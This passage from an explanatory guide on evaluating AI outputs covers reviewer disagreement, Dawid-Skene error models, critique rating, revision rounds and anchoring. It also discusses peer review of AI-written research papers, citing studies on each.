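Adjudication does not necessarily make a verdict more accurate. In a study by Goel and colleagues, three team members checked an AI grader's verdicts on 150 responses. They agreed with the grader on 137 when working separately and on 133 after reviewing all 150 together. The joint review changed at least four of their verdicts, but without an answer key nobody can tell whether it improved them.

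### Discussion after independent verdicts

The Delphi method, which researchers at the RAND Corporation developed in the 1950s, lets experts learn from one another without meeting. Each expert answers privately and gives reasons. A facilitator circulates these without names, and the experts revise their answers over further rounds. Anonymity makes it harder for a senior person to dominate. However, many Delphi studies aim for consensus, which an organiser can easily mistake for accuracy.

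The IDEA protocol (Investigate, Discuss, Estimate, Aggregate) adds an open discussion but does not require anyone to agree. Hemming, in *The IDEA Protocol and performance weighting for expert elicitation*, sets out its steps, which three lawyers could apply to a memo like this:

1. Each lawyer reads the memo alone and privately estimates the chance that it contains a serious fault.
2. The organiser combines the estimates and shows them to the group without names.
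3. A facilitator leads a discussion of the reasons for the differences.
4. Each lawyer privately makes a second estimate.
5. The organiser averages the second estimates.

Suppose the first estimates are 10%, 20% and 75%, an average of 35%. The third lawyer has found the provision in the annex that the memo omits. Once she shows it to the others, their second estimates might be 85%, 90% and 95%, an average of 90%. Discussion helps here because one person has information that the others lack. If she had misread the annex, her colleagues could have corrected her.

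The best evidence that such discussion improves accuracy, and not only agreement, comes from forecasting, where predictions can eventually be checked against events. Hanea, McBride and colleagues (2017), in *Investigate Discuss Estimate Aggregate for structured expert judgement*, used the protocol to predict geopolitical events. It performed well compared with a simple average of forecasts and with a prediction market, where people bet on outcomes. *Classical meets modern in the IDEA protocol for structured expert judgement* found that discussion caused a modest loss of independence among the experts, but that the group's greater accuracy made up for it.

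Neither study involved AI outputs, and whether a geopolitical event happens doesn't depend on a forecaster's professional standards. The result is therefore stronger evidence for discussing factual disagreements, such as whether a memo omits a provision, than for discussing disagreements of judgment, such as how much a missing disclaimer matters. The grant panels mentioned earlier are another reason for caution, because their members agreed more after discussion but their scores didn't become more reliable.

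An organiser can use control memos to test directly whether discussion improves verdicts. She records the group's majority verdict on each memo before and after discussion, then counts the changes from wrong to right and from right to wrong. If nine of 12 changes are improvements, the result is encouraging but inconclusive, because chance alone would produce at least nine about 7% of the time if improvements and errors were equally likely. For at least 15 improvements in 20 changes, that probability is 2%.

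### Modelling each reviewer's errors

Dawid and Skene's *Maximum Likelihood Estimation of Observer Error‐Rates Using the EM Algorithm* (1979) showed how to estimate, without an answer key, how often each reviewer makes each kind of mistake. Unlike a severity correction, their method distinguishes missed faults from false alarms.

Suppose 20% of memos have a serious fault. Dora catches 90% of the faulty ones but clears only 70% of the sound ones. Eli catches 60% of the faulty ones and clears 95% of the sound ones. Dora calls a memo sound and Eli calls it faulty. The probabilities of getting this pair of verdicts are

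- for a faulty memo: 0.2 × 0.1 × 0.6 = 0.012
- for a sound memo: 0.8 × 0.7 × 0.05 = 0.028

The chance that the memo is faulty is therefore 0.012/(0.012 + 0.028), or 30%. Here is the same calculation for every combination in 1,000 memos:

| Dora | Eli | Memos | Faulty memos | Chance of a fault |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sound | Sound | 540 | 8 | 1.5% |
| Faulty | Sound | 300 | 72 | 24% |
| Sound | Faulty | 40 | 12 | 30% |
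| Faulty | Faulty | 120 | 108 | 90% |

An organiser usually does not know the reviewers' error rates in advance. The method starts from a provisional verdict on each output, such as the majority's, and estimates each reviewer's error rates from those verdicts. It uses these rates to calculate the chance that each output is faulty, as above. It then re-estimates the error rates, counting an output with a 30% chance of being faulty as 0.3 of a faulty output and 0.7 of a sound one. It repeats both steps until the estimates stabilise.

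Verdicts from two reviewers are not enough to work out their error rates. There are five unknowns: the share of faulty memos and two error rates for each reviewer. The verdicts provide only three independent numbers, because the shares of the four possible combinations must add up to 100%. With three reviewers there are seven unknowns and seven independent numbers, so a solution is usually possible. With two, the organiser has to estimate the error rates from control items, and small errors in those estimates matter. If Eli actually clears 90% of sound memos instead of the estimated 95%, the chance that the disputed memo is faulty falls from 30% to 18%.

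The method also assumes that reviewers err independently and that each has the same error rates on every output. If Dora and Eli both tend to miss faults in annexes, the 1.5% figure for memos that both cleared is too low. *Variance-Aware LLM Annotation for Strategy Research* (2026) describes an alternative, GLAD, which gives each item its own difficulty. But GLAD gives each reviewer only a single ability score, so it cannot show that Dora raises too many alarms and Eli too few. The paper recommends considering either method when agreement is low (a kappa below 0.4) or when one rater seems biased, although its advice is for AI raters.

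Neither method suits a dispute about standards. The Dawid-Skene model, applied to the boundaries scores, would probably estimate that Rater C's 2s carry almost no information and give them little weight. This would in effect discard Rater C's standard without anyone having decided to.

### Keeping the spread of opinion

Some researchers prefer not to reduce the verdicts to one answer. CrowdTruth, a framework by Lora Aroyo and Chris Welty, keeps every rater's label and treats disagreement as possible evidence that the material or the question is ambiguous. Jury learning trains a model to predict how each rater would judge an output, and lets the developer choose whose predicted verdicts count and in what proportions. A hospital could form one jury of crisis specialists and another with more patients on it, and compare their predicted verdicts.

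Keeping individual labels takes little effort, but it is not yet the norm. Romberg and colleagues reviewed 103 datasets on the quality of arguments and found that only 24 included individual labels. *Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench* argues that the full set of labels would help a benchmark distinguish a model that is wrong from one that agrees with a minority of physicians. To make the labels easier to interpret, Jafari and colleagues suggest asking experts to describe their approach before they start rating. This is better than explaining disagreements only in later interviews, when experts may rationalise the scores they have already given.

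These methods do not distinguish a slip from a minority opinion. If one lawyer gives a "fail" because she overlooked the 30-day deadline, a model trained to imitate her would learn to repeat the mistake. The organiser should therefore correct slips and unclear criteria before treating the remaining disagreement as a difference in standards.

### Measurement, training and release

To find out which of two systems is better, the organiser can usually average the reviewers' independent verdicts. If the reviewers apply different standards, she should also rank the systems under each one. If the same system ranks higher under every standard, she doesn't need to settle the dispute. Otherwise, she should report each ranking alongside the standard that produced it. Reviewers may agree more on some criteria than on others, so averaging their verdicts may be reasonable for active listening but misleading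 for boundaries.

A training signal needs consistent labels. If Rater A scores half the responses and Rater C the other half, identical responses can receive scores about 1.7 points apart on boundaries, and a reward model will learn from that noise. The developer can remove this constant difference by having both raters score everything or having each compare pairs of outputs. For factual disputes, the developer can train on a probability, such as a 30% chance of a fault, so that the model learns less from uncertain labels. For disputes about standards, the developer should choose the standard openly or use a jury with a known composition. Jafari and colleagues suggest giving more weight to clinicians whose approach fits the product, such as a crisis line, but note that this doesn't work for a general chatbot, which may meet a casual user and a person in crisis one after the other.

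A release decision concerns a single output, so the organiser should treat a serious disagreement as a reason to look again. Suppose a missed fault would cost the client $20,000, and a specialist who would certainly find it charges $300 for an hour's check. If there is a 30% chance of a fault, the expected loss from sending the memo unchecked is $6,000, so the check is worthwhile. Even for a memo that both Dora and Eli cleared, the expected loss is $296, almost the price of the check. A majority vote would be a poor rule here because it ignores how much the fault would cost.

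If the reviewers agree on the facts but not on the standard, the person responsible for the release has to choose, and should record the choice so that the next output gets the same treatment. Sometimes a small change satisfies both sides. Adding a sentence that says the user is talking to an AI would meet Rater C's demand and probably not trouble Rater A. But Jafari and colleagues warn that strict boundaries can alienate people who depend on easily accessible support, so a developer who adds the sentence to every response should check whether users stop reading at that point.

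## Written critiques and rounds of revision

Once the lawyers have settled what is wrong with the change-of-control memo, someone has to revise it. The reviser can learn almost nothing about what to fix from a score of six out of ten. They need a critique, which is a written statement of what is wrong and why it matters. The critique has to make sense by itself, because the reviser may be an AI model or a colleague who never speaks to the reviewer.

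### What a usable critique contains

"The analysis of termination rights could be more thorough" is a familiar kind of comment, and a reviser could answer it by adding a page to the wrong section. Suppose the real problem is that the memo omits paragraph 6 of Annex C, which ends the supplier's licence to use the customer's software if the supplier changes hands. The client is buying the supplier. A usable critique would have five parts:

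| Part | In this case | What it lets the reviser do |
|---|---|---|
| Place | The list of triggered provisions on page 2 | Find the passage |
| Fault | The list omits paragraph 6 of Annex C | See what to change |
| Reason | Paragraph 6 ends the licence when the supplier's owner changes | Check that the reviewer is right |
| Consequence | The client could buy a supplier that can no longer do the work | Decide what to fix first |
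| Test | The new version cites paragraph 6 and tells the client to get the customer's consent before closing | Know when the fault is gone |

When a memo omits something, the reviewer should name the source passage and the place in the memo where it belongs. She should also explain her reasoning, because if she has misread an annex, for example, the reviser may then notice the mistake. Some faults, such as a tone that would offend the client, have no simple test, so the reviewer has to read the revised memo herself.

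Reviewers often write down only a remedy, such as "add a paragraph on Annex C". The reviser may then describe the annex without mentioning the licence, which was the reviewer's actual concern. Stating the fault first helps prevent this, and also leaves room for a better remedy than the reviewer had in mind.

*iRULER* (Bai, Muller and colleagues, 2026) describes a tool that gives writers AI feedback against a rubric. It draws similar requirements from research on education and on explaining AI decisions, including that feedback should be specific, justified and actionable. In the experiments, one participant who received only general comments wanted the tool to target the particular sentences that needed work. Another was frustrated by a rubric that gave scores without showing what to improve, until they asked for an example of a better version.

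### Rating the critiques themselves

A critique can have all five parts and still be wrong or trivial. *A dataset of rated conceptual arguments* (Cooper, Oesterheld et al., 2025) presents a way to grade critiques in fields without an answer key, such as ethics, decision theory and the philosophy of mind. The premise is that people who disagree about a conclusion can still agree on whether an objection to it is good. The dataset contains 951 critiques of 442 texts, called positions. Raters scored each critique from 0 to 1 on seven dimensions.

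The same dimensions suit professional work. In the examples below, the position is the memo's advice that the client can safely close the deal once the customer waives its right under clause 14.2.

| Dimension | What it measures | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Centrality | How much of the position falls if the attacked claims are false | An objection that the deal triggers a second provision is central, and one about the date in the heading is not |
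| Strength | How far the critique refutes the claims it attacks | Quoting paragraph 6 is strong, while "there may be other provisions" earns nothing |
| Correctness | The share of the critique's statements that are true | A critique that is right about Annex C but misquotes clause 14.2 loses marks |
| Clarity | How precisely a careful reader can pin down the meaning | "The licence point needs more nuance" scores low |
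| Dead weight | The share that adds no argument or relevant information | "Contracts of this kind raise many complex issues" |
| Single issue | Whether the critique keeps to one objection | A critique of both the missing paragraph and a wrong deadline scores 0 |
| Overall | The quality of the critique, all things considered | A complete refutation buried in errors and waffle might get only 0.5 |

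To set the overall score, raters start with strength multiplied by centrality, which estimates how far the critique refutes the whole position. Suppose a conclusion is true if either of two independent reasons is true, and each reason has a 50% chance of being true. The conclusion then has a 75% chance. Refuting one reason lowers that to 50%, a fall of one third, so an attack on that reason has a centrality of 1/3. A critique that only halves the reason's chance, to 25%, has a strength of 0.5. It lowers the conclusion's chance from 75% to 62.5%, a fall of one sixth, which equals 0.5 × 1/3.

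Raters often could not tell whether a critique was strong but minor or weak but central. With the product of strength and centrality, they don't have to decide. For example, four people rated the objection that approval voting, in which voters may support several candidates, still rewards strategic voting. Their strength ratings ranged from 0.55 to 0.94, but their overall ratings all fell between 0.27 and 0.35.

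One position in the dataset claims to derive a moral conclusion from facts alone. Its premises are that Aunt Dahlia believes Bertie ought to marry Madeline and that all of Aunt Dahlia's beliefs are true. It concludes that Bertie ought to marry Madeline. One critique objects that the first premise already contains an "ought", which is plausible but wrong because the premise only reports what someone believes. Three raters gave this critique overall scores between 0 and 0.05, while Claude Opus 4 gave it 0.9. A better critique objects to the second premise, which is implicitly a moral claim if it covers Aunt Dahlia's moral beliefs. The raters gave that critique between 0.95 and 1.

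Six people rated the critiques, four of them among the paper's authors. Emery Cooper rated 946 and the others between 25 and 211 each, so the dataset largely reflects one person's judgement. To measure agreement, the researchers took a weighted average of the differences between two people's ratings, with at least half the weight on the overall score. The three other main raters differed from Cooper's first ratings by 0.14 to 0.16 on average. On the same critiques, GPT-5, the best of the models tested, differed by 0.20 to 0.21.

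The raters also spent seven to eight hours in meetings discussing their differences on a set of 52 critiques. They were told not to change a rating merely because others disagreed. Their final ratings were within 0.07 of the group's average. Before the discussion, their ratings had been 0.08 to 0.13 from that final average, compared with 0.17 for GPT-5. This comparison slightly favors the human raters, because the average is made up of their own ratings. Most large disagreements came from reading the position or critique differently, and only three large disagreements remained after the discussion.

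Cooper and colleagues also tested whether models could put critiques of the same position in the right order. When a model gets a pair the wrong way round, its error is the gap between the two critiques' human ratings. GPT-5's average error was 0.080, just under half the 0.173 from random ordering. Letting models reason at length before answering made little consistent difference. All the models date from 2025 or earlier, and newer ones may well do better. The scores could also overstate the models' judgement. The AI-written critiques in the dataset are disproportionately weak and the researchers' long ones are nearly always strong, so a model could do fairly well by recognising the style.

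Checking a sample of the comments on a memo for correctness, strength and centrality is enough to show which reviewers produce objections worth acting on, so an organiser doesn't need all seven ratings for every comment. The Aunt Dahlia example is also a reason to let revisers reject a critique, provided they write down why. A reviser who had to satisfy every objection would sometimes replace a correct passage with a mistake.

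### Revising in stages

Correcting the commas in a section that someone later deletes is wasted work, so it is best to look for the worst faults first.

1. In the first pass, reviewers look only for faults that would sink the memo, such as an answer to the wrong question, a missing provision or an invented clause. The organiser then decides whether to repair the draft or start again.
2. In the second pass, on a draft worth keeping, reviewers look for errors of detail, unclear passages and poor wording.
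3. The reviser works through the list and marks each item as fixed, rejected with a reason, or in need of a decision from someone else.
4. A reviewer applies the test for every listed fault, then reads everything that changed, including passages that nobody had criticised.
5. The organiser decides whether to run another round, using a rule that she set beforehand.

A model can carry out the third step in minutes, but it may damage parts of the document that were fine. In *Beyond Single-shot Writing*, Chen, Li and colleagues (2026) tested five AI research agents, which search the web and write long reports. They scored each report against an expert-written rubric, had a language model write realistic feedback, and scored the revised report. When the feedback asked for one missing item, the agents added it more than 90% of the time. But the revisions also lowered the scores on 16% to 28% of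 the criteria that the reports had already covered, depending on the agent and averaged over three kinds of feedback.

OpenAI's agent added 93.6% of the missing items but weakened its coverage of 29.7% of the criteria it had already covered. In a report that covered 20 criteria, it would typically fix one gap and weaken its coverage of six criteria. Requests that concerned only the format, such as adding bullet points, still lowered the scores of 14% to 28% of covered criteria, depending on the agent. Some of these declines may be noise, because the automated grader may score the same passage differently the second time. Noise alone would not explain why the reports' average coverage usually fell too.

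More detailed instructions and a separate agent for revisions did not solve the problem, and over several rounds the agents also undid some of their own earlier corrections. The agents ran on models from 2025, and newer models may do better. A simple precaution is to ask the model for replacement text for the named passages only, and to paste that into the existing memo. The reviewer can then use comparison software to see every sentence that changed.

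### How many faults remain

A small calculation shows what repeated rounds can achieve. Suppose a draft has 10 faults. In each round, reviewers find 60% of the faults, the reviser fixes 80% of those, and the revision adds one new fault. The round removes 0.6 × 0.8, or 48%, of the faults, so if *N* is the number before it, the number afterwards is

0.52*N* + 1

The number of faults falls from 10 to 6.2, 4.2 and 3.2 over three rounds, then levels off near 2.1, where each round removes one fault and adds one. In general, if reviewers find a share *d* of the faults, the reviser fixes a share *f* of those, and each round adds *a* new faults, the number levels off at *a*/(*df*), which here is 1/0.48.

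| Change to the process | After round 1 | After round 2 | After round 3 | Levels off at |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 6.2 | 4.2 | 3.2 | 2.1 |
| Reviewers find 80% instead of 60% | 4.6 | 2.7 | 2.0 | 1.6 |
| The reviser fixes everything found | 5.0 | 3.0 | 2.2 | 1.7 |
| Each round adds half a fault instead of one | 5.7 | 3.5 | 2.3 | 1.0 |

If there is time for only two or three rounds, the organiser gains most by helping reviewers find more faults, perhaps by adding a second reviewer. If the document will go through many rounds, as a contract template might, she should concentrate on preventing new faults. Even if reviewers found every fault, the number remaining would be 1.25 in the long run, which is more than would remain if the number of new faults were halved. Improving the reviser's fixing helps least here, mainly because the reviser already fixes most of what the reviewers find.

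The calculation assumes that reviewers find 60% of the remaining faults in each round, which is optimistic because they tend to find the easy ones first. If they instead always find the same six of the ten original faults, never see the other four, and can see all the new faults, the first round still ends with 6.2 faults. The second ends with 5.4, and the count levels off at about 5.3. The organiser could not tell after one round which situation applied, because reviewers would have found the same number of faults in both. It is therefore usually better to use a different reviewer in the second round than to send the memo back to the first.

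### When to stop

To decide when to stop, the organiser needs to estimate what another round is worth. Suppose each remaining fault would cost the client $400 on average, and a round costs $300. In the first example, the first four rounds reduce the number of faults by 3.8, 2.0, 1.0 and 0.5. These reductions are worth about $1,520, $790, $410 and $210, so she should stop after the third round. Faults that could ruin the work would cost too much to be averaged with the rest, and she should not release the memo while anyone knows of one.

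Two reviewers who read the same version separately can provide a rough estimate of how many faults remain. Suppose the first finds six faults, the second finds five, and three are on both lists. The second reviewer found half of the faults the first found. If she also found half of all the faults, her five imply a total of ten. The two lists contain eight different faults, so about two remain. Ecologists estimate animal populations in much the same way, by marking some animals and checking how many of those they catch later are marked. The estimate will be too low if both reviewers tend to find the same easy faults, and it doesn't count faults that neither of them can see.

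A workable rule for the memo would be to stop revising when every listed fault has passed its test or the partner has accepted it in writing, and a fresh reader of the latest version has found nothing serious. Each round should end with a check, because the last edit may have added a fault. The number of rounds should also be limited. If a third round still reveals a fault that would make the memo unusable, the draft probably has a deeper problem, and starting again may be quicker.

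### Whether experts improve a good draft

A draft with fewer faults than the levelling-off point gets worse with revision. At the rates above, a draft with one fault ends the round with about 1.5. Two medical studies are consistent with this pattern.

For HealthBench, physicians also received answers written by AI models and tried to improve them. Their revisions raised the scores of answers from 2024 models, but not of answers from April 2025 models. These scores came from HealthBench's own rubrics, which, as noted earlier, may penalise physicians for writing briefly, so the physicians may still have had something to add to the newer models' answers.

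Vedadi, Barrett and colleagues (2025), in *Towards physician-centered oversight of conversational diagnostic AI*, tested physician review in a setting closer to clinical work. Google's AI system, guardrailed AMIE, questions a patient by text but must not give a diagnosis or advice. It then drafts a clinical note and a message to the patient, and a physician edits these and decides whether to send the message. In 60 scenarios with actors as patients, experienced physicians oversaw drafts from the AI, from early-career physicians, and from nurse practitioners and physician assistants, without knowing the source of each draft. Other physicians then rated the drafts before and after editing.

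The edits improved the AI's diagnoses in only four scenarios (6.7%) and made them worse in 13 (21.7%). If edits were equally likely to help or harm, a split at least that uneven would occur about 5% of the time, so the evidence that editing did harm is suggestive at best. Edits improved the early-career physicians' diagnoses in 20% of scenarios and those of the nurse practitioners and physician assistants in 16.7%. Vedadi and colleagues note that this pattern could be regression towards the mean. The AI's diagnoses had the highest ratings before editing, so they had less room to improve and more room to get worse.

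The editing had some value that these ratings do not capture. The overseeing physicians consistently removed details the AI had made up, and their edits improved its recommendations for follow-up but tended to worsen its choice of investigations. Overseeing a case also took about 40% less of a physician's time than a full text consultation had in an earlier study. But the independent raters thought the physicians had not edited the patient message appropriately in 43.3% of cases.

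The physicians may have performed worse because they had no training in the task and could not contact the patient themselves. They and the raters may also have wanted different things from a note, since many edits only shortened the AI's long drafts. The study used Gemini 2.0 Flash, now an old model, and all the researchers worked for Google's parent company.

Human review removed most of the serious errors from speech-recognition notes, as described at the start, but those drafts were poor. As drafts improve, reviewers' edits fix less but can still introduce new faults. An organiser with good drafts should therefore ask reviewers to change only what they can give a reason for, and have someone else check the changes.

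The form of the feedback seems to matter for mediocre drafts, which leave more room for improvement. Bai and colleagues had 48 students revise essays by English learners that initially scored about 60 out of 100. One group saw an overall score and a general comment. A second saw a rubric with a score for each criterion. The third used *iRULER*, which adds an explanation of why the essay got each score and not a higher one, and suggests edits that would reach a chosen level. All three groups could get suggested edits from an AI model, but the first two had to ask for them in a chat.

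| Feedback | Average gain, scored with the rubric | Average gain, scored without it |
|---|---|---|
| General comment | 16.2 | 16.1 |
| Rubric with scores | 23.8 | 19.2 |
| *iRULER* | 30.8 | 26.7 |

The *iRULER* group also needed fewer rounds and improved more when later revising an essay without help. However, under the study's strict significance test, its advantage over the plain rubric was clear only when the scoring did not use the rubric.

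GPT-4.1 both suggested the edits and scored the essays, so it may have scored its own kind of writing too highly. Two English tutors who scored 96 of the essays, without knowing which feedback the students had received, agreed closely with GPT-4.1's rubric scores (a weighted kappa of 0.88). This agreement supports the scores, but the tutors used the same rubric, so their scores would not reveal problems the rubric doesn't cover. Some participants complained that the suggested edits made their text longer without adding content. The experiment also changed the explanations and the ready-made edits together, so it cannot show which of them helped. It gives some support to telling revisers why a passage falls short and what a better one would look like, though the revisers were students working on short essays, not professionals.

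### Repairing a draft that should go

A polished draft can lead a reviewer to correct work she should have discarded. Suppose the memo analyses an old version of the services agreement. A lawyer who starts at the first paragraph may correct a dozen details before she asks whether any of it applies, and by then she may be reluctant to discard an hour's work. In Maloo's workplace tasks, outputs that failed a basic requirement still met about 60% of the criteria for depth, so much of such a draft often looks worth saving.

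Psychologists call the underlying tendency anchoring, which means giving too much weight to the first piece of information one receives. Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues (2026), in *Stuck on Suggestions*, measured the influence of AI advice on 28 pathology experts. The experts estimated the percentage of tumour cells in 20 images, and did so again at least two weeks later with an AI estimate in view. A standard measure of such influence is

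weight of advice = (final estimate − first estimate) / (advice − first estimate)

If an expert first estimates 40%, sees an AI estimate of 60% and settles on 50%, the expert has given the AI's estimate a weight of 0.5. Rosbach and colleagues used a related statistical model and found that the AI's estimate influenced the final answer almost as much as the expert's own earlier estimate. The AI's influence grew under time pressure, and more experienced experts relied on it less.

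Experts are sometimes right to let advice influence them. A weight of 0.5 is sensible if the advice is independent and about as good as the expert's own estimate. The experts were more accurate overall with the AI than without it, but in roughly 7% of cases wrong advice overturned a correct answer. A draft memo may well anchor a reviewer more strongly than a percentage does, because it suggests what the question is and which facts matter as well as the answer, but this study did not test that.

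The usual remedy is for the reviewer to answer the question herself before she opens the draft. Besides listing the triggered provisions, as described earlier, she writes about half a page on which version of the agreement applies and what she would advise. If the draft reaches a different conclusion, she checks the agreement to see which is right. If the draft is fundamentally wrong, she discards it.

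When the choice is less obvious, she can compare the expected times, as in the earlier calculation for reviewing a model's attempt first. If a new memo would take six hours and a repair would take two, the repair has to succeed more than a third of the time to be worth trying. Hours already spent on the draft should be left out of the comparison. If an AI system can produce a new draft in minutes, starting again takes little more than the time to review that draft, so discarding is more attractive than it would be with a colleague's work.

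There is little direct evidence that answering first helps. *Epistemic Transfer in AI-Assisted Verification* (2026) describes an experiment in which 552 American adults practised judging health claims. One group saw the AI's answer first, another saw the evidence first, and a third practised with sources. About eight days later, 474 of them judged new claims without the AI. The evidence-first group did no better than the answer-first group, and the estimate slightly favoured the answer-first group. But the AI's answers during practice were always correct, so the experiment could not test whether looking at the evidence first protects people from wrong answers. It also measured what people had learned a week later, not how well they judged the answer in front of them.

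The reviewer should also keep her own answer from the model until it has finished its draft. *Clinician input steers AI toward accurate and harmful recommendations* (2026) includes instructions for an AI system to ask, before it begins its own analysis, whether a clinician wants to share an assessment. As the title indicates, what the clinician shares can steer the AI towards good or bad advice. If the lawyer shows the model her half page first, a draft that agrees with her no longer independently supports her view.

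An organiser can test the remedy with control items. She would prepare some memos that are well written but fundamentally wrong, mix them with sound ones, and randomly assign half of the reviewers to write their own answer first. She would then compare how many bad memos each group discards and how many sound ones it discards by mistake, and measure how much time the extra step adds.

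## Peer review of AI-written research and proofs

A research paper or proof claims something that nobody has established before, so reviewers have no source document to check it against, as a law firm partner does when checking a change-of-control memo against the services agreement. Journals and conferences instead use peer review, in which other researchers judge whether the work is correct, new and important enough to publish.

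### How peer review organises judgement

NeurIPS, a large machine-learning conference, runs a fairly typical process. In 2021 it had 9,122 submissions, more than 8,000 unpaid reviewers and 708 area chairs, who each look after a group of papers. Beygelzimer, Dauphin and colleagues (2023), in *Has the Machine Learning Review Process Become More Arbitrary*, describe how it worked:

1. Area chairs recommend reviewers who know the subject.
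2. Usually at least three reviewers write separate reports, without knowing who wrote the paper.
3. The authors have a week to reply.
4. The reviewers discuss the paper and can change their scores.
5. The area chair recommends a decision, and more senior chairs help with borderline cases.

The third step assumes that the authors understand their own work. A human author usually knows, for example, which experiment worked only on the fourth attempt, and can answer a reviewer's questions about it. In *Responsible Release of AI-Generated Mathematics* (2026), AGMAI, an independent advisory group of nine mathematicians, sets out the traditional norm that authors should understand their paper's argument, have checked it themselves and take full responsibility for it. An AI system can now produce an argument that the person who prompted it cannot understand, check or take full responsibility for.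 The reviewer then has to find the weak points without the author's help.

AI makes papers easy to produce, while the number of experts stays the same. Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) write in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* that growth in submissions had already left many papers with reviewers who were inexperienced or worked in another area. Polished prose makes the problem worse, because reviewers can no longer use careless writing as a sign of careless work. The Indian Express' *Why hundreds of mathematicians have backed a declaration against unchecked AI use* reports that the *Leiden Declaration*, signed by hundreds of mathematicians, warns that AI produces plausible arguments that are hard to tell from correct proofs.

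### What one acceptance proves

Peer review was inconsistent long before AI systems wrote papers. In 2014, the organisers of NeurIPS had two separate committees review the same 166 papers. The committees disagreed about whether to accept 43 of them, or 25.9% (*Inconsistency in Conference Peer Review* (2021) covers the experiment in detail). Beygelzimer and colleagues repeated the test in 2021 with 882 papers, without telling the committees:

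| | Committee B accepts | Committee B does not |
|---|---|---|
| Committee A accepts | 99 | 107 |
| Committee A does not | 96 | 580 |

The committees disagreed on 203 papers, or 23.0%. Two committees accepting papers at random at the same rate would have disagreed on 35.1%, so kappa is about 0.34. Authors withdrew 118 papers after seeing their first reviews, and these are counted as agreements. Without them, the committees disagreed on 26.6%.

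Each committee rejected about half of the papers that the other accepted. Many of these were close calls, and the disagreement rate falls to 16.0% if papers that an area chair marked as borderline count as agreements. But the two committees reached opposite unanimous decisions on 24 papers.

A simple model shows what one acceptance is worth. Suppose every paper either deserves acceptance or doesn't. Let *g* be the share that deserve it, *a* the chance that a committee accepts a deserving paper and *f* the chance that it accepts an undeserving one. If the committees err independently, the 2021 figures require that

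*ga* + (1 − *g*)*f* = 0.227 (the average acceptance rate)

*ga*² + (1 − *g*)*f*² = 0.112 (the share that both committees accepted)

With three unknowns and two equations, the model needs one more assumption. If the conference accepts as many papers as deserve acceptance, *g* is also 0.227. Then *a* is about 68% and *f* is about 9.4%.

| Evidence | Chance the paper deserves acceptance, if 22.7% of submissions do | If 5% of submissions do |
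|---|---|---|
| One acceptance | 68% | 28% |
| Two independent acceptances | 94% | 74% |

The second column applies to an AI system whose papers are mostly poor. A paper from such a system that was accepted once would still probably be undeserving. Real papers don't fall neatly into two groups, so the percentages are only a guide.

If a developer submits ten undeserving papers and each has a 9.4% chance of acceptance, the chance that a committee accepts at least one is 1 − (1 − 0.094)¹⁰, or 63%. Kirgis and colleagues point out that a developer can report the acceptances and never disclose the failures. Acceptance also doesn't show that anyone checked every line, since NeurIPS tells reviewers to examine the core arguments but not to verify all the details.

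### AI-written papers under review

Kirgis and colleagues list two early cases. In 2025, the company Sakana entered three papers by its AI Scientist-v2 system in blind review at a workshop of ICLR, another machine-learning conference. One scored above the acceptance threshold, and Sakana withdrew it as agreed beforehand. At the error rates above, reviewers would accept at least one of three undeserving papers about 26% of the time. The chance was probably higher here, because workshops tend to accept a larger share of papers than main conferences.

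Intology, another company, reported that the main ACL conference on language technology had accepted a paper by its system Zochi. Acceptance there is a harder test, but people helped prepare the manuscript, review it internally and reply to the reviewers. So the result doesn't show how the system would have handled the reviewers' questions by itself.

Agents4Science, an online conference in October 2025, required AI systems to be the main authors and used AI models as the first reviewers. Human experts then assessed the papers that did best, and the conference accepted 48 of roughly 300 submissions. Publishing the number of submissions makes the result easier to interpret, but acceptance is weaker evidence of quality than it would be after blind human review, because AI models chose which papers the experts saw.

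### Ideas before and after someone tries them

Reviewing ideas is quicker than reviewing finished papers. In 2024, Chenglei Si and colleagues asked 49 researchers in language technology to write research ideas, and 79 to review those ideas and an AI system's without knowing which were which. The system generated 4,000 rough ideas per topic, removed duplicates and ranked the rest in a tournament. Reviewers rated its ideas as more novel than the researchers', though often less feasible. The reviewers did not agree closely with each other. When Si and colleagues split them in half and compared which ideas each half placed near the top and bottom, the halves matched 56% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

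*The Ideation-Execution Gap* (2025) tested whether the highly rated ideas led to better research. Its organisers assigned ideas at random to 43 researchers, who carried them out and wrote short papers. Other experts then reviewed the results blind. *Modeling Authentic Research Trajectories* (2026) gives the average changes on a ten-point scale:

| Measure | AI ideas | Human ideas |
|---|---|---|
| Novelty | −1.05 | −0.01 |
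| Excitement | −1.76 | +0.08 |
| Effectiveness | −1.88 | −0.05 |
| Overall | −1.98 | −0.63 |

The AI ideas' effectiveness score fell from 6.00 to 4.13, while the human ideas' score fell from 4.83 to 4.78. The AI ideas lost their lead, but the final gap was not statistically significant, so the study does not show that the human ideas were better. Reviewers have to guess whether an idea will work until they can see the results of a finished project. An organiser who uses expert ratings to choose between AI-generated ideas should therefore run small trials of the top few before committing much money to one.

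### Asking the people who had answered the question

Kirgis and colleagues tried a different kind of review, which they call a shadow evaluation. They took the research questions of two papers that other researchers had submitted to NeurIPS 2026 but not yet made public. One paper was about the structure and control of personas in language models, and the other was about detecting changes in the data given to a model for tables. An AI agent worked on each question without seeing the paper, and the paper's authors graded the result as conference reviewers would.

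The agents ran on Claude Opus 4.8 and had $3,000 of model use and access to hardware for experiments. The organisers extended their deadline from five days to six. The authors rejected both papers, scoring the first 2 out of 6 and the second 1 out of 6. They rated their confidence in these verdicts at 4 and 5 out of 5.

The agents did all the engineering without help and proposed directions close to the authors' own first ideas, but dropped these directions after small tests on hand-picked or artificial data. One reviewer objected that the agent had concluded that no useful signal existed after trying a few signals from inside a model. Both reviewers found the writing hard to follow, even after the organisers asked for a clearer version. When the researchers repeated one task with GPT-5.6 Sol, they saw nearly all the same failures.

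These reviewers were unusually well qualified because they had spent months on the exact question. They also knew that an AI system had written the papers, and they had already chosen their own way of answering. Each paper received only one set of scores, so the study can't measure agreement between reviewers. The study also had no control items. In METR's study of code, maintainers rejected nearly a third of the human changes that projects had already adopted, so strict reviewing is always a possible explanation for low scores. A future shadow evaluation could have another human team answer the same question and not tell reviewers who wrote each paper.

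The faults the reviewers named were serious enough that the rejections are probably right. Both papers also exceeded the conference's page limit, which would have ruled them out before review. But two questions are far too few to estimate how often agents fail, and Kirgis and colleagues plan to test more papers and newer models.

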